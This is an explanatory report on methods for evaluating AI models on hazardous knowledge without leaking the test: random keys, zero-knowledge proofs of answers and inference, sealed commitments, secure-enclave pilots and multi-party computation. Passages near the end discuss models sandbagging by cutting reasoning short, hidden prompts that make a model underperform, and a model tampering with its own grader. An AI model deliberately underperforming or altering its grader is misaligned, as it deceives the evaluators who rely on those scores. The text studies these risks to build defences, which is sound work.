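Hashing fails mainly because anyone can use the published key to test guesses. Two newer proposals also let authors publish a test without its true answers. In one, they publish a single answer picked at random from several correct ones. In the other, they publish only the problems, and developers prove mathematically that their models' answers are right. Researchers designed both to prevent contamination, which is easier than keeping dangerous knowledge from the public.

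### A key drawn at random

*CapBencher*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, developed from a 2025 workshop paper, *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers*. The workshop paper objects to private tests because they require everyone to trust one organisation, and because developers can still tune a model to the test by submitting it repeatedly. It proposes instead giving each question several correct answers, picking one at random and publishing it as the key.

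A question of this kind could read, "A dough has 500 grams of flour and 70% as much water. How many grams of water is that? Give either the answer or the answer plus one." Both 350 and 351 are correct. The author tosses a coin to choose between them and publishes 351. Even a model that can do the sum matches the key only half the time, because the coin toss decided which answer was published.

The highest honest score follows from this. Suppose a question has *k* correct answers, each equally likely to become the key, and a model gives one of them with probability *p*. Whichever one it gives, the chance that the author drew the same one is 1/*k*. Therefore

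expected score = *p* × 1/*k*, which is at most 1/*k*.

A model that scores above this ceiling by more than chance can explain must have information about the draw, most likely from a leaked key. The table shows what to expect with *k* = 2, assuming that a model gives the key whenever it has memorised it and otherwise answers from what it knows.

| Share of questions the model can answer | Share of keys it has memorised | Expected score |
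|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 44% |
| 60% | 50% | 65% |
| 100% | 20% | 60% |

The alarm works best on strong models. The model in the third row has seen a fifth of the keys but still scores below the ceiling, so nobody would notice the leak. Luck also affects scores, especially on short tests. A model that knows everything and has seen no keys will score 60% or more about 3% of the time on 100 questions, but on 1,000 questions it will reach even 55% less than 0.1% of the time.

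*CapBencher* reports that the method accurately detected models that had overfitted to a test, across a range of benchmarks, models and ways of training, and that the altered tests still rank models in the same order. The ranking result makes sense because halving every expected score doesn't change the order, but it does make differences harder to detect. Two models that know 90% and 80% of the answers would score about 45% and 40%. Distinguishing them with the same confidence would take nearly eight times as many questions, which is a serious cost when questions are as expensive as Li and colleagues'.

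The alarm also detects only inflated scores, so it would miss a developer who had used the questions to train its model to fail.

### What the random key gives away

Suppose a bakery secretly bakes its rye loaf at 230°C, and the test asks for either the temperature or the temperature plus one. The published key is 231. A rival can't tell whether the true figure is 230 or 231, but the bread will be the same either way. Adding 100 instead of one would widen the gap, but if the key were then 330, any baker could rule out 330°C and infer that the true figure is 230°C.

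Even when all the candidates are equally plausible, the protection is weak. A reader who sees the key and knows the rule can pick the right answer with probability 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of candidates left, and 1/*k* is also the highest honest score. If the truth were hidden among 10,000 candidates, an expert who knew every answer would score 0.01%, so a key with enough candidates to keep the answers secret would make the test useless.

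Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. If a question has four options and accepts either the right one or the next one on the list, the key narrows the choice from four to two. If the accepted answers are only different names for the same thing, such as "baking soda" and "sodium bicarbonate", publishing either one gives away the whole answer.

A random key is therefore less secure than a hash, because the author has already narrowed down the possible answers for the attacker.

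The method could still help a trusted grader who lends a private test to developers. The grader could draw a different random key for each borrower and keep a record. With 100 questions and *k* = 2, any two keys would agree on about 50. If a model later matched one borrower's key on 80 questions and everyone else's on about 50, the grader would have strong evidence that the leak came from that borrower. Tracing the leak wouldn't make the leaked answers any less dangerous, and a borrower who wanted a low score would have no reason to train a model to match its key.

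### Proving an answer without showing it

With the methods in the last section, a developer could back up a claimed high score only by showing somebody the right answers. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In P4Bench, also from ICML 2026, Zhao and colleagues publish mathematical problems, and developers submit proofs that they have correct answers. Anyone can check the proofs without learning the answers.

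The benchmark uses two kinds of problem. In Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the model gets a list of conditions on variables that are each true or false, and must find values that meet every condition. In the discrete logarithm problem, it gets three numbers *g*, *h* and *p*, and must find an exponent *x* such that *gˣ* leaves remainder *h* when divided by *p*. For example, if *g* = 5, *h* = 8 and *p* = 23, the answer is 6, because 5⁶ = 15,625 = 679 × 23 + 8.

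A textbook protocol for this second problem lets someone prove they know *x* without revealing it. All results below are remainders after division by 23.

1. The prover picks a random number *r*, say 9, and sends 5⁹, which is 11.
2. The checker replies with a random challenge *c*, say 3.
3. The prover sends *s* = *r* + *c* × *x* = 9 + 18 = 27. The powers of 5 repeat every 22 steps, so the prover can send 5 instead.
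4. The checker confirms that 5 to the power *s* equals the first message times *h* to the power *c*. Here 5⁵ is 20, and 11 × 8³ is also 20.

The checker learns nothing about *x* from *s*, because the random *r* masks it. Someone who doesn't know *x* can prepare a reply to one challenge in advance, but anyone who could answer two different challenges could work out *x*. With numbers this small, a cheat could succeed by luck, so real systems use enormous ones.

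Zhao and colleagues use a more general tool, the zk-SNARK, which produces a short proof that needs no back-and-forth. They write the rule for checking an answer as a circuit, a fixed series of arithmetic steps. The problem and the circuit are public, and together they determine which answers are correct. The developer feeds in its secret answer and proves that the circuit accepts it. Zhao and colleagues report that the benchmark separates leading models effectively and that making and checking the proofs is practical.

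P4Bench works without an answer key because a SAT or discrete logarithm problem contains everything needed to check an answer. Most questions about laboratory work need a reference answer written by someone who knows the subject. The same is true of a question about why a rye loaf turned out gummy, since a program can't tell from the question alone whether "too little acid" is right.

An attacker can also use the check to confirm guesses. The proof itself doesn't help, but the circuit is public, so anyone can run candidate answers through it privately. This does no harm in mathematics, where the answer to a test problem is of no use to anybody and authors can easily generate new problems. For a scientific question with 10,000 plausible answers, the authors would have to build a reference answer into the public check, perhaps as a hash. An attacker could search for it as before, so the answer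 key wouldn't stay secret even though the developer's answers would.

A valid proof shows only that the developer has a correct answer, which could have come from a person or from ordinary software for solving such problems rather than from the language model. A developer who wants a low score can also withhold proofs.

### Sealing the key

The owner of an answer key could keep attackers from testing guesses by publishing what cryptographers call a commitment. The owner hashes the key together with a long random string, publishes the hash, and keeps the string secret. Someone who guesses an answer correctly can't confirm it without also guessing the string, and a string of 128 random bits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. A hashmark lacks this protection because it uses the question, which every attacker can read, in place of the secret string.

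*TRUCE* (2024) proposes a form of private testing in which the owner of a test gives such a commitment to auditors and to the companies whose models it tests. At each evaluation, the owner proves in zero knowledge that it is using the same test. An auditor could therefore check the quality of the questions and answers once, and everyone could be sure that the owner hadn't swapped them later.

The owner could also prove that the model's answers, marked against the sealed key, earn the reported total. This is easy when marking only requires comparing letters. If a language model marks written answers against a rubric, the owner would have to prove that the grading model ran correctly, which is much harder. Outsiders also can't mark their own answers, which a hashmark was meant to allow. They can still work out the key from the totals if the owner accepts too many submissions. But of the methods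 in this section, a sealed key is the only one suited to hazardous answers.

### Proving which model answered

None of this ties a score to a particular model, but *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to do so. The developer commits to the model's weights, runs the model on a public set of inputs and proves that the committed weights produced the outputs. The developer can then package the proofs into a certificate showing that a model with these secret weights reached the stated score.

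*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) states the claim exactly for language models. The proof shows that a model with the committed weights, given this prompt and this source of randomness, produces exactly this text. The person asking helps set the randomness, so the developer can't just pick a convenient sample. The proof also covers the rule for when the model stops writing, because otherwise a server could cut an answer short and still have a valid proof.

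Checking such a claim by repeating every step would require the weights and a powerful computer. Instead, the prover commits to all the intermediate numbers and writes each step as an equation whose error should be zero. The checker picks a random multiplier for each error, and the prover shows that the products add up to zero. If any error isn't zero, the sum almost certainly won't be zero. Further random checks stop the prover from lying about the sum. For Sable, Solberg calculates that a false claim has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰³ of passing per attempt.

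These equations need whole numbers, but companies run their models on rounded decimals, and the rounding can change with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles at once. Most proof systems therefore use a whole-number copy of the model, so the score they prove is the copy's and may differ slightly from that of the model people use. In Sable, the copy of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Knowledge scores seem to be less affected. The copies of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU.

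The mismatch also appears in FlashProve, an open-source prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that when researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number copy's first choices, none matched at every position.

### What the proofs cost

Proof times have fallen very quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights. VerInf needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports from Anthropic's paper. A later system, FlashProve, handles about 110 tokens a second for the same model on one H100 graphics processor, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve,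 its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| System | Model | Weights | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system cited by *DiFR* | LLaMA-2-7B | 7 billion | 2,646 |
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2-13B | 13 billion | 0.39 |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 51 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 0.009 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 0.023 |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress. Maverick uses about 17 billion of its weights for each token, so proving it takes less computation than its size suggests. Solberg calculated the zkLLM figure by dividing its 803 seconds by the 2,048 tokens it covered.

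That division matters because *DiFR* repeats a much higher estimate for zkLLM of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, plus 23 days for the commitments. The estimate counts the full proving and commitment time again for every token. A prover can instead process all the tokens of a finished answer in one pass, and it has to commit to the weights only once per model.

Proving still takes far more computing time than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the same text from Qwen2.5-32B, and FlashProve needs about 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as a standard system. Proving is slow on ordinary processors even for small models. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens took 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and 526 seconds for a larger one.

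These multiples matter less for an exam than for a public chatbot, because the developer has to prove only one run. Sable proves 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds for about 6.4 cents. If each of the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio took that many tokens, proving the whole exam would take about 33 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $81. The proofs would fill roughly 180 gigabytes, and one processor core could check them in under seven hours.

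The systems' limits on length and type of input are a bigger obstacle than the price. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, including the question, while a model that reasons at length may write many thousands before it answers. Sable reaches 16,384 tokens but ran out of memory at 32,000. It also produces proofs only for text, and more than half of the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test include an image.

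Faster checks exist, but they give weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to its intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a small sample for checking. zkLLM took 388 seconds on the same model. But the sample includes some of the model's weights, so a company with a secret model might not want to use this method.

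### Who still sees the questions

A proof of inference can reveal information about the model. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that someone who collected about 19,000 of its proofs could reconstruct every weight, so he recommends it only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes might leak something about the weights.

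*NanoZK* (2026) can hide the prompt from whoever checks the proof, but the company running the model still reads it. So far, its measurements cover only small pieces of a model.

In principle, a developer and an evaluator could split the work of proving the score on a secret exam. The developer would prove that the committed model gave a sealed set of answers to a sealed set of questions. The evaluator would then prove that those answers earn a certain score against the sealed key.

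| | Developer | Evaluator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Sees | Sealed | Sealed |
| Questions | Sees | Sees | Sealed |
| Model's answers | Sees | Sees | Sealed |
| Answer key | Sealed | Sees | Sealed |
| Total score | Sees | Sees | Sees |

The public could then verify the total score without seeing anything hazardous, which isn't possible with a trusted grader alone. An auditor would still have to vouch for the quality of the questions, and the developer could still keep the questions and train on them. Secure enclaves could do the same job with much less computation for anyone willing to trust the hardware.

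### What a proved score leaves open

Proofs of inference would prevent a developer who wanted to look safe from having a weaker model take the exam, or from changing right answers to wrong ones before sending them in. Outsiders who tested Claude Fable 5 in 2026 had a related problem, though no cheating was involved. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the service passed some of their prompts to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting.

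If users could check the replies they receive against the same commitment, they would also know that the model being sold was the one that was tested. This use was among those that attracted the most attention at the *AViD Workshop 2026*. However, companies would have to attach proofs to ordinary replies, and UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve.

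How much cheating a proof prevents depends on what it covers. FlashProve's main benchmark checked one token per request, though its developers also tested a version that checks every token of the reply. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's proposal, avoids the whole-number copy by checking a random sample of the real model's work. Under its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That may be tolerable for a customer who mainly wants to know that a cheaper model didn't write the whole reply, but in a multiple-choice exam, changing a single token can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

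Hidden instructions can matter just as much, because if a developer secretly told its model to answer like a beginner, the low score would still be a real output of the real weights. Solberg requires the checker to receive the full text given to the model, including any instructions the developer added, and to reject a proof that covers anything else. Song's scheme lets the developer keep those instructions secret if it has committed to them, which would be a poor choice for a safety test.

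A developer could also run the exam many times with different instructions and publish the lowest result with a valid proof. The evaluator can prevent this by fixing the questions, instructions and settings in advance. Solberg notes that a server could also refuse to answer until it gets favorable randomness, so the evaluator has to count refused requests.

A proof of this kind can't show that a model lacks knowledge. It shows what the weights produced in response to one prompt, and a refusal or a deliberate mistake is as easy to prove as an honest answer. Song notes that his scheme doesn't protect against a model that strategically cuts its own reasoning short. The developer could also commit to a version that doesn't refuse and prove its score, but the proof wouldn't show that this version was trying to answer correctly, or that the evaluators had found the best way to question it.

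A proved high score is therefore much more informative than a proved low one, because a model is very unlikely to get hundreds of hard questions right by accident. Developers have the least reason to volunteer proof of a high score, so a regulator or a contract would probably have to require it.

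## Running the test where neither side can look

A zero-knowledge proof can hide a model's weights from the evaluator, but the developer still receives the questions because the model runs on the developer's machines. The developer could instead send the weights to the evaluator, who could then test the model privately, as evaluators already do with open models. Developers very rarely agree to this for their best models because the weights cost a great deal to produce and anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards.

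In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a leading model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret. They propose that both sides instead send their secrets to a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated area designed to keep the machine's operator from reading its contents.

### What the chip does

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

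Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new encryption key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. An employee of the cloud company who copied the memory would get only encrypted data.

The chip also provides attestation, a signed statement of which code is running. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the testing program. The chip signs the list of hashes. Before sending the enclave a secret, anyone can compare these hashes with those of the software they expect, and they will find a mismatch if even one line of the program has changed.

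Because a matching hash doesn't show that the software is safe, Trask and colleagues want every layer above the chip's firmware to be built from public source code, in a way that gives everyone an identical copy. An evaluator can then read the code, build it, hash the result and confirm that the enclave is running that program.

The evaluator also sends a random number for the chip to include in its signed statement, so nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one. The statement contains a public encryption key too, and only the enclave that produced the statement can read data encrypted with that key.

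Trask and colleagues explain the idea with the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes both. Each millionaire checks that the enclave is running this program and then sends it their balance, so they learn only who is richer.

### An evaluation step by step

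A test of a language model works in a similar way, with the weights and the questions in place of the bank balances. If a program can do the marking, the procedure is as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree which model to test, how to mark it and who will receive the result. They can exchange mock versions, such as a fake model and invented questions in the right format, so that each side can write code that works with the other's.
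2. One side rents and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side asks for an attestation and checks it.
4. Both sides upload their material over encrypted connections. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator sends the questions, the answer key and the marking code.
5. Each side reads the other's code, but not the weights, questions or answers, and approves it. The enclave runs only code that both have approved.
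6. The model answers the questions, and the marking program compares its answers with the key.
7. The enclave releases the agreed result to the agreed recipients, and the host shuts it down.

The protection in the last step depends on how much information the result can contain. A total out of 100 has only 101 possible values, which is less than seven bits, so a malicious program could leak very little through it. It could leak far more through full written answers. Because repeated totals can reveal the answer key, the evaluator still has to limit the number of runs, which it can do by withholding approval.

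### Code that one side wants to hide

Developers may object to the fifth step because the code that runs a model can reveal how they designed it. Evaluators may also want to hide their methods. Trask and colleagues point out that even a secret program of this kind consists of basic operations, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, that public software libraries provide. A developer can therefore black out the secret parts of its code while a tool checks that they use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

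This protects the questions but doesn't guarantee an accurate score. Code that uses only approved arithmetic can still make the model perform worse, for instance by slightly distorting its activations. A developer who wanted a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge could hide such a change in the blacked-out parts.

An evaluator could look for this by also running a public test in the enclave and comparing the result with the score ordinary customers get from the same model. A large gap would be suspicious, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring because the hidden code could treat biology differently from other subjects.

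### A rehearsal with public material

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops open-source software for working with other people's confidential data, tried the method in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot as the first practical test of enclaves on Nvidia's H100 graphics processor for an AI evaluation across two organisations.

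Anthropic provided GPT-2 in place of its own models, and the institute hosted five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of its confidential tests. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of the model and the data, and the two organisations reviewed and signed the code. The enclave, on Microsoft's cloud, then received the model and the data, ran the evaluation, returned the results to the researcher and shut down.

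Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so about 96% of the time was spent on work done by people. The team says the enclave causes a slowdown of less than 5%, but this figure comes from earlier work on the hardware, not from the pilot.

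The pilot showed that two organisations could complete the whole procedure. It was a weak test of security because the material was already public, and a thief would have gained nothing from it. The outside researcher could also see the model's design, which a developer would normally want to hide. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the run didn't show whether the method could handle a large model. Five rows are also too few for a meaningful score. A real case would probably take more work than the 28 minutes spent here, since nobody had to persuade lawyers or security staff to release a valuable secret.

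### A secret benchmark and a proprietary model

The test that Isaac and colleagues announced in August 2026 used material that both sides actually wanted to protect. Google DeepMind provided Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model whose weights are secret, and two organisations tested it separately. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

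The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. AVERI encrypted them and sent them to an enclave with an Intel processor and one H100 on Google's cloud. AVERI then decrypted the model's responses, and its staff graded them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

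The AILuminate prompts included biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Trask and colleagues don't report how many prompts concerned biology or how the model did on any subject.

AILuminate also measures something different from the Virology Capabilities Test. Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025) designed it to assess how well a system resists harmful prompts, so it is closer to *BioTIER* and its refusal tests. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 pilot used an enclave to mark hazardous biological knowledge against a secret answer key, although the procedure would allow it.

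Trask and colleagues acknowledge three departures from their own design:

- Google's software for running the model included proprietary parts. Replacing them with open-source code was too much work for the project, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders couldn't build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because each build uses a private signing key. The source code is public, however, and the build process has outside validation.
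- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

These gaps matter more in combination. Enclaves are usually trusted because the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to see inside one. But here the cloud company, Google, also owned the model, so it was the party that was not supposed to see the prompts. Only Google could read some of the code that handled them, and the evidence about what else was running also came through Google. A deliberate leak seems unlikely, because a few prompts would be worth much less to Google than its reputation. Still, AVERI had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests.

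An evaluator could easily improve part of this by insisting that a separate service verify the attestation, or that the test run in another company's cloud. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine its enclave service in 2025, and NCC Group (2025) found no major vulnerabilities in the design or implementation. Its *Public Report* describes a version in which Intel runs the separate verification service.

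Larger models would be harder to test. The H100 processor used in the pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion weights would need at least 13 H100s, even at one byte per weight. Trask and colleagues plan to connect many processors over encrypted links. The 2024 pilot team warned that the timing of messages between processors could then reveal proprietary information about the model, which a test on a single processor can't show.

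### Agreement takes longer than computing

The enclave accounts for little of the effort. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review had become the main bottleneck. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a designer's account of work on OpenMined's software, reaches a similar conclusion from interviews and workshops with AI laboratories, researchers and other organisations between 2021 and 2023. It reports that even when the protections worked, collaborations struggled because people found the technical guarantees hard to interpret and weren't sure how the agreed rules would apply. Participants in the 2024 pilot wanted something as simple as the padlock a web browser shows for a secure site.

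This is a serious drawback when developers release new models every few months. But much of the work could carry over from one test to the next. If the developer changes only the weights, the hashes of the reviewed software stay the same, and neither side has to read the code again. A new model design or a new kind of question would probably require another review.

A government standard could shorten the negotiations. On 27 March, NIST, the American standards institute, confirmed in its *Announcement* (2026) that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had signed a research agreement with OpenMined. They will study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, data or benchmark has to stay confidential, for example because of trade secrets or national security. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards. The announcement doesn't mention biology, and its example of something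 to measure is AI's effect on productivity.

### Computing on secrets that stay split

Secure multi-party computation offers similar secrecy without a special chip. Each side keeps its secret on its own machines, and the two exchange masked numbers to compute the result.

Suppose the model consists of a single weight, 7, and the question is the number 9. The developer and the evaluator want to multiply the two numbers without either revealing their own to the other.

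1. A helper who knows neither secret gives the developer the numbers 5 and 11, and the evaluator 3 and 4. They look random, but the helper has made sure that 11 + 4 = 5 × 3.
2. The developer subtracts its first helper number from the weight and sends the result, 7 − 5 = 2. The evaluator does the same with the question and sends 9 − 3 = 6.
3. The developer multiplies the 6 it received by its 5 and adds 11, which gives 41. The evaluator multiplies the 2 it received by its question, 9, and adds 4, which gives 22.

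The two results add up to 63, which is 7 × 9. The developer has seen only a 6, which could have come from any question, depending on the evaluator's random number. The evaluator has likewise seen only a 2. The two sides can use 41 and 22 in the next calculation without adding them, and combine their shares only at the end. Real systems work with remainders after division by a very large number, so that neither side can learn anything from the masked numbers. They can also replace the helper with another protocol.

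A language model does billions of multiplications for each token, along with other operations that are harder to do on split numbers, so the two sides have to exchange an enormous amount of data. *TRUCE*, the 2024 proposal mentioned in the previous section, reports measurements of both methods from running four models on an unprotected H100, in an H100 enclave, and with a multi-party system called EzPC.

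| Model | Unprotected, milliseconds per item | Enclave | EzPC | EzPC slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base (small language model) | 1.37 | 1.61 | 1,322 | 965 times |
| Airavata (Hindi language model) | 8.32 | 8.45 | 12,157 | 1,461 times |
| Llama2-7B (language model) | 52.98 | 53.54 | 12,269 | 232 times |
| VGG16 (image classifier) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 329 | 598 times |

The enclave slowed Llama2-7B by about 1% and BERT-Base by about 18%, although BERT-Base's slowdown was only a quarter of a millisecond. These are averages over ten items each, so small differences may not mean much. They suggest that an enclave's slowdown matters less for larger models, and the Llama figure fits the "less than 5%" that both pilots cite.

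At these rates, all 5,153 items that *TRUCE* lists for Llama2-7B would take under five minutes in the enclave and about 17.5 hours with EzPC. With EzPC, the two sides would exchange about 199,000 gigabytes of data, or about 39 gigabytes per item.

That would be tolerable for a short multiple-choice exam. WMDP-Bio would take a little over four hours if each question took as long as one of these items. But the items were only 100 tokens long, and the times are too short for the model to have written a long answer. When a model reasons at length before answering, each token it writes adds work, so the same method could take hours per question. The gap may be smaller now, because the figures are from 2024 and these systems have been getting more efficient.

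EzPC also requires both sides to know the model's architecture. Its fastest versions assume that both sides follow the protocol, but other versions can protect against cheating. Multi-party computation is therefore most attractive when the two sides don't trust any chip maker and the model is fairly small.

### Whom the evaluator still has to trust

According to *Attestable Audits* (2025), an enclave lets an evaluator use an untrusted cloud provider only if the chip maker is trustworthy. Anyone who obtained the chip maker's certification keys could make an ordinary computer look like a genuine enclave. Trusting the chip maker is also a political problem for some governments, because AMD, Intel and Nvidia, which made the chips in these pilots, are all American.

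The chip's lowest layer of software is also closed, so outsiders can't rebuild it. Trask and colleagues argue that this risk is limited because every customer gets the same version, so the cloud operator can't give one victim a special copy. This is a good reason to worry less about targeted sabotage, but an ordinary flaw would still affect every customer at once.

Attestation shows that the intended software is running on the intended kind of hardware, but it doesn't guarantee that the system has no vulnerabilities or backdoors (*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain*, 2024). Researchers have broken earlier enclaves by inducing faults in the hardware and by inferring secrets from side effects such as timing. The operator also has the machine in its building, which makes physical attacks easier.

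The way people set up an enclave can matter as much as the chip. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits describes its audit of a WhatsApp service that uses enclaves to process users' data. Researchers had already published attacks that extract encryption keys from older versions of AMD's enclave firmware, so WhatsApp's owner, Meta, had to make the app check that a server had recent security updates before trusting it. The attestations also initially contained no timestamp or random number from the user, so the app could not check whether they were fresh. A small evaluation team could easily make similar mistakes.

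Evaluators can limit the damage from a break-in by keeping the answer key out of the enclave. On a multiple-choice or multiple-response test, the enclave can encrypt the letters the model chose and send them to the evaluator, who marks them on a separate machine. Someone who broke into the enclave would then get the questions and the model's answers, but not the key. But the developer has to trust the evaluator's marking, unless the evaluator proves in zero knowledge that it is correct.

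Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave could stop a model that tampers with its own test, because the altered software would no longer match the attestation. This would help with models that search for the grader, as Beam did. But the signed hashes describe the software as it was when it loaded, so the enclave would have to keep checking for later changes.

### Checking questions that outsiders cannot read

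A developer that cannot see the questions cannot point out faulty ones. In a double-blind test, a company could therefore face restrictions because of a high score without being able to check whether the answer key was right.

*TRUCE* offers a partial remedy, which is to have an auditor read a random sample of the questions. If a share *a* of the questions is sound, the chance that all *k* questions in the sample are sound is about *aᵏ*. If 95% of the questions are sound, the chance that a sample of 100 contains no faulty ones is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. An auditor who finds no fault in 100 questions can therefore be fairly sure that more than 95% of the whole test is sound.

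A sample of 100 questions would be nearly a third of the Virology Capabilities Test, which is a lot of hazardous material to show another person. The calculation also assumes the auditor recognises every faulty question, which is optimistic when specialists often disagree.

The evaluator can commit to the questions before the audit so it can't swap them afterwards. An enclave makes this easier because it can check the uploaded questions against the commitment directly, without a zero-knowledge proof.

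An auditor can also learn something about a test's quality without reading any of it, by running a program on the questions inside the enclave. The program could look for near-duplicates or for shortcuts like the ones in WMDP-Bio. But someone qualified still has to read at least part of the answer key to judge whether the answers are correct.

### Answers that somebody has to mark

In the 2026 pilot, AVERI's staff read the responses themselves, which hid the responses from Google. But in a test of hazardous biology, this approach would require several people to see detailed and possibly correct answers.

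A grading model inside the enclave could mark the answers instead, so that nobody reads them. It needs its own memory in addition to what the model under test uses, and it can make the same mistakes as other grading models. Before the real run, an evaluator could measure how often its marks match experts' marks on harmless questions, though it might do worse on hazardous ones.

The evaluator then has to decide whether to keep the model's answers. If the enclave deletes them, they can't leak, but nobody can investigate a surprising score. A grading fault like Reflection AI's stray dollar sign would be very hard to find from the total score alone. The enclave could at least report how many answers were right, wrong, refused or unreadable. Those counts reveal little about biology and would have drawn attention to the dollar sign fault.

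If the evaluator wants to keep the answers in case of a dispute, the enclave could encrypt them and split the decryption key between the evaluator and a government institute. Both would then have to agree before anyone could read them.
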